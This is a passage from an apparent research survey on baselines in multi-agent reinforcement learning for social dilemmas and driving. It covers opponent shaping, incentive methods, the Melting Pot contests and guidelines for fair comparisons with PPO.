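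Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained PPO agents in self-play for 20 billion steps, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They tested the agents on 10,000 new scenarios, once with copies of themselves and once among vehicles that replayed recorded human trajectories. The agents collided in 1.0% of scenarios with copies and 2.7% with replayed vehicles. Some of the crashes with replayed vehicles were unavoidable because those vehicles do not react, but the agent was at fault in 2.1% of scenarios.

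Adding a penalty for straying from a policy fitted to 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions to 0.7%. Every car in training runs the same policy, so the penalty makes the agent's co-players more human-like too. The success rate hardly changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%, because the agents left the road more often (1.4% instead of 0.6%). With 30 hours of human driving data, the success rate reached 97.6%.

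Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with networks about a tenth of the size and far less experience. Their two models scored 30 and 29 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They also ran 63 test scenes in which one car approached a junction on the main road and another approached on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road let the other one through. Hiding the line from the agents changed the result in only one scene. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority, and Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too much on the cooperation of other vehicles.

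### Why driving is kinder than a dilemma

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes have been in zero-sum games, while driving is probably general-sum. The Gigaflow result is therefore relevant to mixed-incentive learning, but it does not show that PPO self-play overcomes social dilemmas.

Suppose two cars meet at a junction. If one goes and the other yields, the first earns 1 and the second earns 0. If both yield, they are stuck and each loses 1. If both go, they crash and each loses 10. The game has two good equilibria, one for each order of passing. Neither car gains by breaking an agreed order, because the car that should yield would cause a crash and the car that should go would cause a stand-off. Selfish learners that come near either equilibrium therefore stay there. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each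 player gains by abandoning mutual cooperation.

Crashes hurt the driver who causes them, so drivers who look considerate are often acting out of self-interest. Gigaflow's reward also penalises each driver for running red lights and stop signs, which builds some of society's rules into the individual reward, much as Yang and colleagues' bonus for cooperating did in the public goods game. In Clean Up, by contrast, a player is not individually penalised for never cleaning.

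Co-players that learn may also matter less in driving than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where replacing half of an agent's opponents reversed the outcome. *DriveZero* (2026) reports the same PPO training with and without self-play. Without it, a single car learns among recorded and rule-based vehicles. With it, up to ten more vehicles also use the learning policy. The self-play versions trained for twice as many updates but had no consistent advantage across six evaluations.

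### What a self-play score hides

In driving, the self-play score does not reveal whether separately trained populations have learned incompatible conventions. One population of cars might learn to let the main-road car go first while another learns the opposite. Within either population, the cars earn 0.5 each on average. When cars from different populations meet, they either both go and lose 10 each or both yield and lose 1 each, for an average of −5.5. Cross-play, in which agents meet co-players they did not train with, exposes the difference. Two runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds may be enough to produce these opposite conventions.

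In a social dilemma, self-play scores may also not show how easily others can exploit an agent. The table gives the row player's average payoff in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, using the original payoffs.

| Strategy | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 1.04 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 0.98 | 3 |

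Unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players both earn 3 per round with copies of themselves, so their self-play scores are identical. Against a defector, unconditional cooperators earn −1 per round and tit-for-tat players earn almost 1. This matters for IPPO with common reward because it learns unconditional cooperation in the single-round game. Its high score therefore holds only when the other agents come from the same training run.

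Always defecting has the lowest score in self-play but earns more than any other strategy against unconditional cooperators. Averaged over the three co-players in the table, it scores 2.35, slightly more than tit-for-tat's 2.33. With twice as many tit-for-tat players in the test group, its average falls to 2.02 and tit-for-tat's rises to 2.50. Testing with strangers is therefore not a neutral measure of cooperation either, since the ranking depends on which strangers the researcher chooses.

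Cross-play would also help interpret the earlier results from Simple Adversary, where IPPO's allies scored higher than MAPPO's but faced an adversary that may have learned badly. Pairing each algorithm's allies with the other's adversary would show whether the gap came from the allies or the adversary.

### Melting Pot and its 2023 contest

Melting Pot, the suite from which SocialJax took most of its games, was built to test agents alongside unfamiliar players. It separates the *substrate*, meaning the map and rules, from the *background population* of co-players. Researchers train a *focal population* on the substrate for as long as they like, then test it in scenarios that mix focal agents with background players it has never met. In *resident* scenarios, focal agents are the majority, which tests whether they keep cooperating with unfamiliar visitors present. In *visitor* scenarios, they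 are the minority and have to adapt to the background players' habits.

Most background players are reinforcement learning agents that the designers trained with special rewards to behave in a chosen way. Some also use a simple script to switch between behaviours. In Clean Up, focal agents may join a group of altruists or a group that takes turns, or they may be joined by free-riders or by players who clean only if others do. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, they may join players who cooperate until the first defection and then retaliate for the rest of the game.

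*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition based on this protocol. Entrants supplied agents for four games with 7 to 16 players: Clean Up, Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, Allelopathic Harvest (where players benefit from agreeing on which colour of berry to plant) and Territory: Rooms (where they claim walls and can eliminate one another). Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios. The final ranking used 51 hidden scenarios, with 80 episodes per submission, and was based only on the focal agents' average return.

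The baselines held up well, with only 8 of the 73 teams in the first phase and 8 of the 23 in the final beating the best one. The established baselines were an actor-critic method, V-MPO (a policy-gradient relative of PPO) and OPRE (a method designed for adapting to co-players). The organisers also supplied IPPO as starter code, and most submissions built on it, but the contest paper's main results do not include a separate score for it, so they do not show how far unmodified IPPO was behind the leaders.

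The scale of the scores is also unclear. In one place, Trivedi and colleagues say that a score above 1 beats the best baseline from an earlier Melting Pot paper. In another, they say that a random policy and "exploiters" (agents trained directly on the test scenarios) were used to find the best and worst methods for the scale. This matters because a baseline that had never encountered the test players is much easier to beat than one that had trained with them.

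The winning entry was a set of hand-written rules for each game rather than a learned policy, and its designers refined the rules by watching how the agents did. In Clean Up, the agents first line up along a wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the rest pick apples. Learning-based entries also beat the best baseline, including some that reshaped the rewards, combined imitation with reinforcement learning or trained agents on the team's summed reward with VDN. One entry combined PPO with rescaled value targets, a form of the value normalisation that helped MAPPO in team games. It also changed the rewards, so its result does not isolate the effect of either change.

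High focal returns often came at the expense of the background players. In Territory: Rooms, the winning agents fired a harmless beam when they first met, and identified any player that did not fire back as a stranger. In one recorded game, two focal agents eliminated the only background player and then divided the territory. In a Clean Up scenario with background players that reciprocate, focal agents cleaned just enough to get the others cleaning, then switched permanently to eating apples. This is close to the extortion that Weis and colleagues describe, and it improved the agents' ranking.

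Trivedi and colleagues found that the problem was worse for hand-written entries than for learned ones. They noted that the top two teams won by excelling in a few games despite doing very badly in others, and that the hidden scenarios may have resembled the public ones more than intended. They recommend ranking entries game by game and using several measures of welfare, including the background players' return.

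*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor contest, which was for agents built on language models. The contest kept the resident and visitor modes and the hidden scenarios, and added a final in which the five best entries played one another. Contestants wrote only the code around the language model, which was the same for every entry, so a team could not win by paying for a stronger one. A good baseline keeps the learner constant in the same way.

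### Matching the baseline's company

If a new method trained with a varied pool cooperates and IPPO, trained only with other IPPO agents, defects, the difference may come entirely from the pool. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, PPI trained on a mixed pool cooperated, while A2C trained in pairs of learners defected. That comparison alone would have suggested that PPI solves the dilemma, but A2C also cooperated when trained on the mixed pool.

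A method that trains with a pool of co-players needs to be compared with a plain learner trained on the same pool, with the same memory and the same information about who its co-players are. Training both learners with and without the pool separates the effect of the pool from the effect of the method, and shows whether the method works only in combination with the pool.

A description of the co-players used in training should include the share of games against each kind, how the researchers generated the fixed ones, whether the others keep learning, and whether they share weights with the agent. For Gigaflow, it should also include the randomised reward weights, which make the drivers balance their goals differently.

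Test co-players need the same description as training co-players, along with an account of how the two differ. A random strategy drawn from the training distribution may be new to the agent, but it is still the kind of opponent the agent trained against. The test with unfamiliar co-players that takes the least compute is cross-play between seeds. Five independent training runs of a two-player game already give ten pairings of agents that have never met, with no extra training. Weis and colleagues found cooperation between learners that trained together, and cross-play would show whether their agents also cooperate across runs. Reporting the co-players' returns beside the agent's own would distinguish an agent that cooperates with unfamiliar co-players from one that exploits them.

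A plain learner also needs its hyperparameters retuned when its co-players change. Weis and colleagues tuned them separately for each experiment, and the best learning rate for A2C ranged from 0.0005 to 0.005 depending on the co-players. An IPPO baseline tuned for self-play could therefore fail in a varied pool of co-players simply because it was not retuned.

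## How baseline choice has changed conclusions about cooperation

Most new methods for mixed-incentive games change a plain learner in one of two ways. Opponent shaping still maximises the agent's own payoff but accounts for how the agent's behaviour changes what co-players learn. Incentive methods keep the learning rule and change the reward. The two use different information, so a fair baseline for one can be a poor baseline for the other.

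### Opponent shaping

Jakob Foerster and colleagues started this family in 2018 with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A plain learner follows the gradient of its own return V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and treats the co-player's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the co-player is about to take a gradient step of its own, of size η, and maximises the return it will get after that step. To first order, this adds one term to the agent's gradient:

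η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁.

The first factor measures how the agent's parameters change the direction in which the co-player learns. The second measures how much the agent gains when the co-player's parameters change.

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, LOLA's extra gradient term is zero because the co-player's gradient is −2 whatever the agent does, so LOLA agents defect. In the repeated game, an extra act of cooperation gains the co-player 4γr − 2, where r is the agent's reciprocity. Raising r by 0.1 raises that gain by about 0.4, and the agent earns 4 more each time the co-player cooperates. LOLA's extra term therefore adds an incentive to reciprocate that is missing from the plain gradient. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that LOLA learned tit-for-tat in this game.

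LOLA needs to know the co-player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, according to *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One variant replaces the parameters with a model fitted to the co-player's observed actions, but still assumes the payoffs and learning rule are known.

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) avoids the derivatives by treating the co-player's whole learning process as one long game. Each move in this long game is a complete policy, which the agent plays for one match before the co-player updates. The agent maximises its total reward over all matches, so a policy that gets less reward now but teaches the co-player to cooperate can be the best choice. In matrix games M-FOS receives both players' policies as input, and in Coins it receives the game state and both players' rewards.

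LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness) assumes that the co-player picks actions according to their estimated long-run value, and shapes those values. Advantage Alignment reduces the same idea to a change in the advantage. In the form given in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, agent i replaces its advantage at step t with

Aⁱₜ + βγ Hₜ × (sum of the co-players' advantages at step t),

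where Hₜ is the discounted sum of agent i's own past advantages and β sets the strength of the effect. Hₜ is positive if the game has gone better than the agent expected, and negative if it has gone worse.

In a prisoner's dilemma where both players cooperate half the time, the agent's own advantage is −1 for cooperating and +1 for defecting, while the co-player's average advantage is +2 if the agent cooperates and −2 if it defects. If βγHₜ is 1, the agent's modified advantages are +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, so it learns to cooperate. If βγHₜ is −1, they are −3 and +3, which strengthens its incentive to defect. Common reward also adds the co-player's advantage, but always with the same weight. Here the weight depends on how the co-player has treated the agent, so the agent learns reciprocity instead of unconditional cooperation. The formula fits directly into PPO, and setting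 β to 0 gives plain PPO as a control. The method requires the co-players' advantages, and therefore their rewards or an estimate of them.

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues introduce COALA-PG in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024). The method gives the agent a memory that spans many episodes, and the co-players update between episodes. An ordinary policy gradient over the whole sequence can then credit an action in an early episode with its effect on what co-players do much later. The agent acts only on its own history and needs no model of the co-players' learning rule, but training requires co-players that keep learning across the episodes it observes.

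### Changed incentives

Inequity aversion, from Hughes and colleagues, subtracts two penalties from an agent's reward: α times the average amount by which co-players are ahead of the agent, and β times the average amount by which it is ahead of them, both measured on rewards smoothed over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, this lowers the exploiter's payoff from 5 to 5 − 6β and the victim's from −1 to −1 − 6α. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once β exceeds 1/3, but mutual defection remains one because the first penalty makes being exploited even worse. The game thus becomes a stag hunt, and two agents that start by cooperating half the time reach joint cooperation only if β exceeds 2/3 + α.

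The method needs every agent's reward at every step, and it assumes that equal behaviour earns equal rewards. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested it in a version of Commons Harvest where apples are worth 1.5 to five agents and 0.5 to the other five. The low-reward agents could not keep up, and the penalty for falling behind led them to stop moving. Under social value orientation, low-reward agents instead attacked the high-reward ones, which also narrows the reward gap. Both groups cooperated more after Demir and colleagues rescaled each agent's smoothed reward to the range that agent had experienced, and let each agent learn the standing of only the agents in view.

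Social influence, introduced by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, gives an agent a bonus for changing what co-players do. To compute the bonus, the agent compares a co-player's action probabilities given the agent's actual action with the average of those probabilities over the actions the agent could have taken. This requires the co-player's policy or a learned model of it. The bonus depends on the size of the change, regardless of whether it benefits anyone.

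In Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents (LIO), each agent can reward its co-players, and it learns which actions to reward by tracking how the rewards change the recipients' next update. In the prisoner's dilemma, a reward of more than 2 for cooperating makes cooperation the better choice. LIO requires access to every agent's actions, and it is also partly a shaping method because it accounts for the recipients' learning.

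*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* proposes DRIVE, in which neighbours report their rewards to each other and adjust their own by the difference. If one player exploits the other, their payoffs swap, so the exploiter gets −1 and the victim gets 5. Against a cooperator, cooperating then earns 3 and defecting earns −1. Against a defector, cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is the better action in a single round whatever the other player does. DRIVE relies on truthful reports, and a false one can lead to an unjustified penalty. Other methods use a central planner that observes all payoffs and redistributes them.

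*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict which of a co-player's actions would hurt the agent most. When the co-player takes such an action, the agent gives up some of its own reward to fine the co-player. The fine is larger for worse actions, and agents punish less often if past fines had no effect. In the paper's public goods game, contributing lowers a player's payoff by a net 0.4, and four co-players can each impose a fine of δ. If all four fine players who don't contribute, contributing gives the higher payoff once δ exceeds 0.1. The experiments use 0.7.

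### Seven comparisons

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) trains agents on a utility that rises with co-players' returns and with equality. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) introduces FCGrad, which computes one gradient for the agent's own return and one for the group's average. If the two point in opposing directions, FCGrad takes the gradient of whichever return is lower, removes the part that opposes the other gradient, and follows what remains. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group's total return with the sum of the logarithms of the agents' returns, so the same gain counts most when the agent with the lowest return gets it.

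| Paper | Plain baseline and its reward | Baseline tuning | Runs | Extra access of the new method | Reported gap | What the gap shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | A2C on own reward; A2C on group mean | Learning rate | 10 in Clean Up, 1 in Harvest | Everyone's rewards | Clean Up: 0.31, against 0.12 (own) and 0.18 (mean) | About a third of the lead over selfish A2C comes from sharing rewards |
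| Kim and Sycara | IPPO on own reward; IPPO on group mean | None in main text | 4 | Everyone's rewards | Clean Up: same mean return as group-reward IPPO, with less inequality | Fairer shares, not more reward |
| Lee, Wang and colleagues | Selfish gradient learner; selfish PPO in Coins | None in main text | 5 | Training against a pool; average of both returns in self-play | Average score 0.82, against 0.39 | Shaping in the prisoner's dilemma, none in Coins |
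| *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* | Basic policy gradient on own reward | None in main text | 20 | Neighbours' rewards | More cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and Coins | The effect of changing the payoffs |
| Tang and colleagues | A2C on own reward, with a punishing action | None reported | 5 | Automatic fines that cancel the gain from defecting | Cooperation in four games where A2C mostly defects | The effect of the fines |
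| Xu and colleagues | MAPPO on group total | None in main text | Not stated | None beyond the baseline's | Clean Up: about 120 apples, against 40 | Faster early learning |
| Demir and colleagues | DQN on own reward | None in main text | Not in main text | Reward reports from visible agents | Coins: near-full cooperation, against returns near zero | The effect of reward information and fairness terms together |

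Only Kim and Sycara compared their method with PPO in both its selfish and its cooperative form.

### Rewards that only one side receives

In SocialJax, IPPO scored 0 in Clean Up when agents trained on their own rewards and 970 when they trained on common reward. A method that uses co-players' rewards can therefore beat a selfish baseline in that game by a wide margin, even if nothing else about the method helps.

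Papers that include both baselines show the size of this effect. Wei and colleagues' method beat selfish A2C by 0.19 reward per step but beat A2C trained on the group's mean reward by 0.13. The second lead is still substantial, and it better measures what the fairness term adds. In their Clean Up runs, every pair of agents trained on the mean reward settled into one cleaner and one free-rider, while nine of the ten pairs trained with the new utility shared the cleaning.

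In Kim and Sycara's version of Clean Up, with four agents and fixed starting positions, a second IPPO baseline trained on the group's average return changed the conclusion. Selfish IPPO and inequity aversion failed to learn, so a comparison with those two alone would have led readers to credit FCGrad with solving the dilemma. The second IPPO baseline matched FCGrad's mean return, but by having one agent clean and another collect most of the apples. Its Gini coefficient was 0.558, compared with 0.223 for FCGrad, where 0 means equal rewards.

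Another of their baselines narrows the claim further. It adds the two gradients with fixed weights, 0.3 for the agent's own return and 0.7 for the group's average, with no rule for conflicts. With four agents, this is almost the same as reward exchange at a ratio of 0.37. The baseline's Gini coefficient was 0.266, about 87% of the improvement in equality. The conflict rule also does little by itself in the simplest dilemma. With a single cooperation probability per agent, the selfish gradient is −2 and the gradient of the average is +1. Removing the opposing part leaves 0, so the probabilities don't change.

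Even comparing a method with IPPO under both selfish and common reward can be too weak a test. In SocialJax's Clean Up, altruistic SVO agents scored 1,411, well above both of these baselines, but IPPO with reward exchange at a ratio of 0.5 scored 1,780. SVO therefore looks like an advance only if the comparison leaves out that setting.

Lee, Wang and colleagues' method, DUOS, has the same problem, though it is easy to overlook. DUOS learns an update rule by playing thousands of simulated lifetimes, and the finished rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and past matches. But when two copies met during this meta-training, the researchers credited each with the average of both agents' returns, which in the prisoner's dilemma is a common reward. Copies of DUOS later cooperated in 99.8% of final rounds, whereas selfish learners paired with each other defected. Only the DUOS agents had a learning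 rule shaped partly by shared rewards.

### Learners that stand in for PPO

Five of the seven papers use A2C, a basic policy gradient or a deep Q-network, rather than PPO, as their main plain learner. This can be a sound choice for a control. The DRIVE paper, for example, implements all its incentive methods on the same simple learner so that any difference comes from the incentives, and the learner's age matters little for that purpose.

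The choice of baseline matters more in games where selfish agents could do well. In Tang and colleagues' stag hunt, each of four agents can hunt hares for 1 point, or two or more can hunt a stag together and share 10 points. Independent A2C learned to hunt hares. Joint hunting can be an equilibrium for selfish agents, so this may be a failure of exploration, and the experiment does not rule out that a tuned PPO would have learned to hunt the stag.

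Their baselines also faced a harder problem than the new method. Each baseline had to learn when to use a punishing action that lowers the punisher's own reward, and agents tend to leave such punishment to others. The new method applies its fines by a fixed rule, so its agents cannot keep more reward by declining to punish. The researchers also set each fine to offset the gain from defecting (1.1 in Coins, where a stolen coin is worth 1). In an ablation, the collective reward in Coins fell from 24.6 to 0.01 when a random network chose whom to fine, but stayed at 24.6 when the adaptive frequency was switched off. Accurate, sufficiently large fines produce the cooperation, and the adaptive frequency matters only against opponents that never respond.

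An older method can perform poorly as a baseline because of its settings. The DRIVE experiments ran inequity aversion with α = 5 and β = 0.05, and it failed in the prisoner's dilemma. With their payoffs (0 for exploiting, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for being exploited), the threshold for β is again 1/3. At 0.05, defection is still the better action whatever the co-player does, so no learner could have cooperated. The paper correctly notes that inequity aversion needs careful tuning, but the experiment didn't test how a tuned version would compare. The LOLA curves in the same figures come from earlier papers, not new runs.

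The DUOS tournament has the clearest case of a score gap that shaping did not cause. In Coins, DUOS scored 0.68 and the selfish PPO learner scored 0.30, on a scale from the worst entrant to the best. Yet the rule DUOS had learned for this game multiplied each update by almost exactly 1, which makes it an ordinary policy-gradient learner. Since neither agent used shaping, the difference between their scores must come from implementation, settings or opponents. A reader who saw only the ranking would attribute it to shaping.

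### What "MAPPO" can mean

The reward can determine whether MAPPO's agents cooperate, but the critic does not, so a MAPPO result is hard to interpret without knowing the reward. For instance, SocialJax's default settings for Clean Up give MAPPO and IPPO different rewards, so a paper that uses them and reports that "MAPPO cooperates more than IPPO" has compared two rewards.

Xu and colleagues do state the reward, and theirs is the fairest of the seven comparisons in the information each side can use, because both objectives use every agent's returns. But they trained for only 300,000 environment steps, a thousandth of what SocialJax used for the same game, with episodes of 100 steps instead of 1,000. By the end of training, two of the seven agents trained on the sum of returns were harvesting, while the others cleaned or did nothing. Agents trained on the sum of logarithms all harvested about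 equally. This shows that agents learn faster at the start with the logarithmic objective, perhaps because it scales each co-player's reward down by that co-player's expected return and so reduces noise. It does not show that agents trained on the summed objective would stay at 40 apples with longer training.

Xu and colleagues also describe separate networks for each agent and a critic that estimates the value for that agent alone, which is closer to IPPO than to the usual MAPPO. They recommend HAPPO as a stronger baseline for future work.

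### A controlled precedent from competitive games

The best evidence that weak baselines can mislead a field comes from two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Plain self-play can fail badly in these games because policies may cycle, as they do in matching pennies. Researchers therefore built specialised algorithms on three game-theoretic ideas: fictitious play, where an agent trains against the average of its past opponents; double oracle, where it trains against a mixture of past best responses; and counterfactual regret minimisation, which reduces regret separately at each decision point. In their papers, PPO appeared mostly as a baseline that the specialised algorithms outperformed.

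Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that the baselines had lost because they were not tuned enough. They measured exploitability, the average amount that a perfect opponent would win against a policy, which is 0 at a Nash equilibrium. Few researchers could compute this exactly for games of a realistic size, so the team wrote code to do it in 30 to 90 seconds for five games with 6 to 27 million decision situations. One was a version of Liar's Dice, and the others were tic-tac-toe and Hex variants in which players cannot see each other's moves.

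The experiment had two stages.

1. For each of seven algorithms and five games, they ran 50 randomly drawn configurations with three seeds each, a total of 5,250 runs.
2. They took the five best configurations for each pair of algorithm and game and ran each with ten new seeds, another 1,750 runs. New seeds matter because a configuration that won the first stage may have won by luck.

Every run lasted 10 million steps, and all algorithms used the same network size and the same number of trial configurations. The three generic policy-gradient methods, PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (which keeps each update small and pulls the policy towards randomness), performed about equally well and better overall than the other four. The algorithm based on regret minimisation was uncompetitive in every game, and the one based on double oracle was uncompetitive in most. Fictitious play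 and R-NaD, a specialised policy-gradient method, matched the generic methods in a few cases but usually did worse.

The researchers acknowledge that four of the five games are similar, that they did not test dozens of variants of the losing algorithms, and that all methods were still improving when training stopped. They also expected the generic methods to win, and gave them a starting value for the entropy bonus that earlier work on magnetic mirror descent had found effective. That value is larger than researchers usually choose for single-agent tasks, which may be why earlier baselines did so badly.

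The matching-pennies example shows how much the entropy bonus can matter. Without a bonus, each update with a step size of 0.1 moved the policies about 8% farther from equilibrium. With a bonus of 0.3, each update near the equilibrium moved them about 3% closer, so the same learner converged.

In the prisoner's dilemma this remedy does not help, because a bonus of 0.3 leaves the best selfish policy cooperating only about 0.1% of the time. Selfish learners there go straight to mutual defection instead of cycling around a good outcome. The two kinds of game also differ in what counts as success. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same value, so less exploitability is always progress. In a general-sum game, mutual defection can be an equilibrium, so a defecting baseline would score perfectly on a measure of how much an agent could gain by deviating.

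Baselines can come to look weak in mixed-incentive games for the same reasons as elsewhere. Rudolph and colleagues note that researchers gain little by reporting strong baselines, and that a shared belief that plain methods fail discourages people from tuning them. The belief that IPPO always defects could have the same effect, and it would do most harm in games such as the stag hunt, where better optimisation might change the result. Rudolph and colleagues also warn that head-to-head results depend on the opponents. In the DUOS tournament's game of Chicken, DUOS came third, but it came first in a version without one strongly exploitative entrant. The naive learner came second of seven in the full version, ahead of DUOS, LOLA and M-FOS.

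### Is a defecting baseline a straw man?

Researchers who work on opponent shaping have a good answer to much of this. Their methods are meant to produce reciprocity between agents that each want only their own payoff. Common reward solves a different problem, because it removes the conflict and yields agents that anyone can exploit. The proper control for LOLA is therefore a selfish learner, and if that learner defects, its defection motivates the method. No known tuning of IPPO makes two selfish copies reliably learn to reciprocate. The comparison with Rudolph and colleagues fails because PPO was already moving toward the right outcome in their games and only needed to be more stable.

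Theory supports this answer for the prisoner's dilemma, where two identical learners that start by acting at random never become reciprocal enough for cooperation to earn more than defection. Experiments show the same result, including Shcherbinin and colleagues' test of IPPO. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports that plain multi-agent training drove language models to the greedy payoff in every environment it tested, so the result also holds for large pretrained networks. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) uses two PPO-trained language models as its baseline, then replaces one with a shaper that updates only after it has seen several of the other model's updates. A selfish baseline is the right choice there because neither model receives the other's reward.

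A shaping agent can also get a naive learner to cooperate by changing its own policy over time, which no plain learner has been seen to do. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner's cooperation against DUOS rose from about half the rounds to 92.9%. When Lee, Wang and colleagues replayed the same matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the change in DUOS's policy produced the cooperation. But DUOS itself cooperated in only 16.4% of the final rounds, and its reward doubled while the naive learner's halved. This is strong evidence of shaping but no evidence of mutual cooperation.

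The relevant test of mutual cooperation is how each method does against a copy of itself. The table gives these self-play scores from the same study, averaged over 50 matches and scaled so that the worst entrant scores 0 and the best scores 1. SHAPER is a successor to M-FOS that acts on its own history, and Reciprocator rewards agents for returning favours.

| Method | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
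|---|---|---|---|
| Naive selfish learner | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| LOLA, with a fitted model of the co-player | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| M-FOS, trained against naive learners | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| SHAPER | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Reciprocator | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| COALA-PG, reconstructed | 0.09 | – | – |
| DUOS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner does about as badly as the theory predicts, but M-FOS and the reconstruction of COALA-PG do about as badly. M-FOS rises to 1.03, slightly above the best entrant, when trained on a different schedule where it increasingly plays another M-FOS learner. Reciprocity between selfish agents therefore depends on the co-players in training as well as on the shaping method. The COALA-PG result is weak evidence about the original method, because the reconstruction keeps only the part that shapes naive learners. In Chicken,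 the naive learner beats every shaper except DUOS, so testing only the prisoner's dilemma would give a misleading picture of how much shaping helps.

The published gaps may also be hard to reproduce. Lee, Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce each method's published results before including it in the tournament. LOQA and Advantage Alignment failed this check and did not take part. Reciprocator passed with its released code but not with the formula in its paper, and M-FOS did better in Coins than originally reported. The team was promoting a rival method, so another group might have reproduced the results that it could not. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* chose Advantage Alignment because it had worked in complex games.

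The reply also does not address differences in experience. Reciprocator plays 2,048 practice matches against its opponent per update, in a tournament where each pairing lasts 50 matches. DUOS spent 40% of its base training against copies of itself, 40% against naive learners and the rest against players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. The naive learner had no such preparation. Plain A2C learned to cooperate when Weis and colleagues gave it a memory and a varied pool of co-players, so the claim that selfish baselines cannot reciprocate holds for agents that train only with copies of themselves. It is unknown how much of the lead of M-FOS or DUOS would remain against a recurrent PPO agent trained on the same pool for the same number of matches.

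## Rules for a fair comparison

Researchers comparing a new method with plain PPO often change the reward, the information, the settings or the opponents along with the idea under test. Some of these differences are unavoidable, because a method may need information that IPPO does not use. In a fair comparison, researchers keep these factors the same where possible and report any remaining differences.

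| Item | What to hold equal or disclose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The reward each agent trains on, including bonuses and clipping | Common reward removes the dilemma, so a lead over selfish agents may come from the reward alone. |
| Information during training | Any access to co-players' rewards, observations, actions or policies | The information may explain the lead, and it may be unavailable outside a simulator. |
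| Tuning budget | Configurations tried, seeds for each, search ranges and the rule for picking the winner | More trials raise the best score found, even if the algorithm stays the same. |
| Environment steps | All steps in the game, including practice matches | A slow learner that stops early looks like a bad one. |
| Wall-clock compute | Training time on the same hardware and software | Equal experience can cost very different amounts of time, which a user could spend on more training. |
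| Network size | Parameters per network and in total, and any memory | A larger network can represent more behaviour, and separate networks multiply the total by the number of agents. |
| Co-players | Who the agents meet in training and in testing | Cooperation pays against some co-players and loses against others. |

*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method's expected success rate on a single-agent navigation task rose from 65% after one tuning trial to 80% after 35 and 84% after 200. Readers can use curves like this to compare methods at any tuning budget, whereas a single tuned score doesn't show how many trials were needed to reach it.

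Tuning is more complicated in social dilemmas because researchers usually pick the configuration with the highest collective return. For a selfish baseline, they can end up with an entropy bonus so large that agents cooperate by chance. The discount factor, episode length, memory and reward clipping also change what a selfish agent should do, so they should be the same for every method. Researchers can then tune the settings that affect how well agents learn, such as the learning rate, batch size, clipping range and an entropy bonus that is small relative to the payoffs.

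### What surveys of practice found

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published from 2016 to 2022. Win rates for QMIX, the most popular algorithm in the sample, varied widely between papers on the same StarCraft maps. On the map *MMM2*, differences in game version and training length explained some of the variation, but win rates still differed between papers that matched on both and on every other detail they reported. Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper is therefore risky.

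Of the 75 papers, a third gave no measure of uncertainty, and roughly 40% of those from 2021 had no ablation. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2024), which presents a library of fast multi-agent environments, reports that half of the 75 used one environment and another 30% used only two.

Even within one environment, the choice of tasks can change how algorithms rank. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original StarCraft benchmark data, in which QMIX beat VDN across 14 maps. On a subset of six maps, two from each level of difficulty, they performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

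A follow-up by Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from 2022. QMIX's scores still varied widely between papers, uncertainty reporting had not improved, and independent learners had disappeared as baselines. MAPPO appeared in only 16% of the new papers.

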